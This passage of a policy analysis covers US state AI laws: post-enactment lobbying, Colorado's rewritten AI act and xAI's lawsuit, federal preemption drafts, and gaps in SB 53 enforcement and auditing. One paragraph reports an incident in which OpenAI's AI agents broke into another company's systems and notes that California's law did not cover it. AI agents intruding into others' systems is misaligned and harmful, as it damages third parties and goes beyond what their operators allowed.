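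Companies also keep lobbying after a bill passes. *Three Essays on Lobbying* (You, 2014) analysed more than 633,000 federal lobbying reports and found that almost half the lobbying on specific bills between 1998 and 2012 took place after enactment. It argues that firms are then bargaining over details that Congress left to agencies. *Psst, wanna change the law?* (Haeder and Yackee) reports, for example, that more than 1,250 organisations lobbied on the Affordable Care Act, and that hundreds of groups later lobbied the White House office that reviews the regulations under it.

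If the same holds for state AI laws, lobbyists will concentrate on states such as New York and Colorado, where officials can write rules. Companies have less to lobby about in California, where the agency lacks that power, but the state also can't tighten SB 53 without a new bill.

### Colorado's two-year law

Colorado's SB 24-205 required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 but complained of its "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A narrower statute later replaced it.

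| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Legislators fail to agree on amendments |
| August 2025 | A special session fails again and postpones the start date to 30 June 2026 |
| About September 2025 | The governor's working group begins six months of consultation |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump's executive order criticises the law by name |
| 17 March 2026 | The working group publishes a much narrower framework |
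| 9 April 2026 | xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sues Colorado |
| 24 April 2026 | The Justice Department joins the suit, and the state agrees to pause enforcement |
| 27 April 2026 | A magistrate judge approves the pause |
| 1 May 2026 | Legislators introduce SB 26-189 |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs it |

xAI made six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. It argued that the law would force it to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the law banned discrimination but exempted efforts to increase diversity. The Justice Department argued that the duty to prevent unintended disparities violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) described this as the department's first intervention in a case against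 state AI rules. Attorney General Phil Weiser did not oppose its joining and asked the court, together with xAI, to pause the case. No judge has ruled on any of the constitutional claims.

Colorado's replacement law removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). It did not favour every business, because it also dropped an exemption from some duties for firms with fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to Priebe and Riley's *Colorado's AI Reset* (2026).

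### Business, Washington or the court

xAI's lawsuit can't explain why Colorado's new AI law, SB 26-189, is so much narrower than the old one. The working group had already proposed dropping many of the old law's duties three weeks before xAI sued. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) notes that SB 26-189 resembles that proposal in some respects.

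Trump's order is harder to rule out. The consultation started before the order, but the working group published its framework three months after it. Legislators removed the provisions that the order attacked most directly, but businesses had been objecting to those provisions for almost two years. Priebe and Riley, lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, conclude that business pressure and the working group mainly determined the content, while federal pressure hurried the last two weeks and strengthened the case for a narrower law. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the replacement effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration.

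Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the law, and he publicly supported a federal ban on state AI regulation, which Weiser opposed. But he and the business groups had also sought changes in 2025 and failed twice, so their support alone doesn't explain the success in 2026. The new factors in 2026 were a draft produced by six months of negotiation, the federal order, and the lawsuit. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement, which suggests that the draft had led at least one of the law's main defenders to settle.

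The lawsuit probably mattered most for bargaining power. Until late April, the 30 June start date put pressure on companies to reach a deal. The pause spared them enforcement even if legislators did nothing, while supporters of the old law now risked a court striking it down. But the framework had been public for six weeks by then, so the pause more likely discouraged a late attempt to restore the old duties than produced the new terms.

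The research on federal programmes would not have predicted Colorado's reversal, because there was no change of party and Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governorship throughout. The governor's reluctance to sign the law may have been a better warning sign.

The enforcement pause also covers the replacement law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the magistrate judge's order, Weiser can't investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes its rules to file that request, and had not done so by mid-November 2026. If the state adopts its rules in the last days of December, xAI could wait until late January to file, and the judge would then need time to decide. The state will therefore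 probably be unable to punish violations from the law's first several months, even after the pause ends. EPIC points out that the rewrite removed many of the provisions the company had attacked, so some of xAI's claims may no longer apply.

### Federal threats in December 2026

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Forty state attorneys general and hundreds of legislators from both parties objected, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

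Trump's December 2025 order could not cancel state laws, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. It tried to discourage states from keeping them by threatening to withhold federal funds, including the broadband money that Virginia's legislators were worried about, and by telling the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states. After the Colorado case, the department backed xAI again in August 2026, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Neither the Colorado law nor the Minnesota ban is an AI safety law. In the Minnesota case, the department filed only a statement of interest, which gives the court the department's opinion without making it a party.

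The department would find it hard to join a case against SB 53 the way it joined the Colorado case. The judge let it join that case because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows the federal government to intervene in equal protection cases of general public importance. A law on safety frameworks does not treat people differently by race or sex, so a challenger would need other arguments. The most likely are that the state forces companies to speak by making them publish safety plans, and that one state is regulating the whole country's AI industry. The speech argument is serious, but courts often uphold rules that make companies disclose facts about their products. OpenAI and Anthropic would also be awkward plaintiffs because they publicly supported Illinois's law.

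Congress is the larger threat, because a federal statute could displace all three AI safety laws at once. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covers state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The same week, OpenAI published a plan it called "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write California's, New York's and Illinois's laws into federal law and then bar the states from regulating further (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Senate negotiators had a stricter draft by September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

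| Proposal | Federal duties for AI developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Ten-year ban on state AI regulation |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Address and disclose catastrophic risks, with outside checks | Three-year ban on laws targeting model development |
| OpenAI's plan, June 2026 | Duties taken from the three state laws | Replaces them permanently |
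| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care, with federal power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitments | None directly |

Preemption would not necessarily leave people less protected. The Senate draft's duty of care resembles the one in SB 1047, which no state has enacted, and a federal power to stop a release would go further than any current state law. The gains and losses under the Obernolte–Trahan draft would be more evenly balanced. If its three-year ban began in early 2027, the draft would cancel Illinois's first two years of audits but replace them with federal checks twice a year. The worst case for safety is a federal law that bars the states from acting and then goes unenforced. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, raises a related objection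 to using California's law nationally, which is that the law has no regular check on whether companies comply.

The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

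A voluntary accord doesn't displace any state's law, and it gives nobody the right to sue a company that breaks it. It could still weaken state laws if companies use it to argue that state duties are redundant. If a federal agency formally adopted the accord's standards, companies might also be able to follow those instead of the state requirements, because all three safety laws accept an equivalent federal standard as a substitute. But companies that have hired auditors by January will find it harder to argue, as trade groups did in California and Illinois, that qualified auditors barely exist.

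### Writing Colorado's rules

If Congress and the courts leave the state laws alone, companies can next try to influence how officials apply them. Carpenter and Moss would call it capture if the industry repeatedly steered officials away from the public interest.

Colorado's rulemaking is the best-documented case, although it concerns automated decisions. SB 26-189 applies only when software "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, loan or medical care, and the attorney general can define that phrase further. Depending on the definition, the law could cover most hiring software or exempt any employer whose manager glances at the score before deciding.

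In October, Crenshaw wrote to the state on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). He thanked it for "constructive revisions" after industry's September comments, then asked for a narrower test of material influence, at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and a binding version of the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Technology and banking groups also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay sought stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the same hearing.

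This is weak evidence of capture. Consumer groups took part, and the October draft kept the start date of 1 January 2027 despite the businesses' main request. The Chamber could have praised the revisions whether they removed protections or merely corrected mistakes. The promise of lenient enforcement is a clearer concession, but a state introducing an unfamiliar law might reasonably begin that way even without lobbying.

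### Checking companies under SB 53

In California, the greater danger is that nobody checks whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to find out that a company had ignored its safety framework. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had also weakened the safeguards for whistleblowers. For instance, the law does not protect a contractor who reports a skipped test.

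The confidential quarterly summaries of in-house risks go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that they could become a formality unless the office analyses them and shares what it learns. Ten large developers would file about 40 summaries a year, which a few capable analysts could read closely, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone does because the filings are secret. The secrecy makes sense, since a frank account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers and competitors. The office could publish combined findings without naming companies, which would at least show that someone had read the summaries.

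The first serious test of SB 53 came in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. The law did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The incident was excluded because the law's definition of an incident had been narrowed in September 2025, less than a year earlier, as a concession to industry.

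The attorney general does not appear to have announced any fine under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. That could mean companies are complying, or that the state can't detect violations. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation also limits what enforcement can achieve. Suppose a developer could save $3 million by skipping tests it had promised in its framework, and the state had a one-in-five chance of finding out. The expected fine for one violation would be at most $200,000. Even if the state were certain to find out, the company would lose less than it had saved, unless customers, investors or courts also punished it.

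Staffing may be the tightest limit on enforcement. New York's office had one full-time employee in September 2026. Developers must pay fees to the office, so a company can't threaten to withhold money from an inspector it dislikes. But an office that small will still depend on the companies to explain their filings.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, do give the companies that kind of hold, since each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, suggests how much this matters. Where factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them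 from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

Auditors in Illinois will have the same reason to please the companies that hire them. The state could copy the solution by collecting fees from developers, as New York does for its office, and assigning the auditors itself. That would work less well for AI. An inspector can measure smoke a second time and compare the numbers, but deciding whether a company has "substantially complied" with its safety framework takes judgement, so a second auditor might honestly disagree with the first. Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors, and there may not be enough by 2028. But a frontier developer has more to lose from a scandal than a small factory does, which may keep its auditors more honest.

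### How far to rely on company expertise

Evidence on industry influence over AI policy was mostly opinion before the first safety laws passed. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems governments take up, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. Newer records can be more specific. California's list of cuts to SB 53 shows concessions to opponents in detail, and OpenAI proposed the whole structure of its own regulation in its plan for a federal law.

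There is a serious case for involving the companies anyway. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, argues that frontier developers hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. Because the technology changes so quickly, a state that regulates without that knowledge risks writing ineffective rules into law. The guide recommends letting developers design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and having government bodies check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

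Ball gives an example of how quickly a technical rule can age. Many thresholds based on the computing power used in training missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most advanced systems but gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. He adds that only the developer can take primary responsibility for tasks such as making a model resist manipulation or watching for illicit requests. Officials who wrote rules on these tasks without consulting the companies would probably do it badly.

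This argument supports consulting companies about how to test a model. It is a much weaker reason to let them decide how strict the rules should be, who checks them or what stays secret, because their interests differ most from the public's on those questions. The argument also depends on verification, and Singer and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government hears about serious incidents. Without those changes, SB 53 relies on trusting companies and includes little of the verification in their formula.

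Few people understand both AI and regulation, and they move between government and AI companies. Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert report behind SB 53 and contributed to the 2026 guide, now works at Anthropic. Ball, who advised on the guide, is at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, since all three did the work before changing jobs. But state agencies have to recruit from the same small group as the companies they oversee, and the companies can usually pay more.
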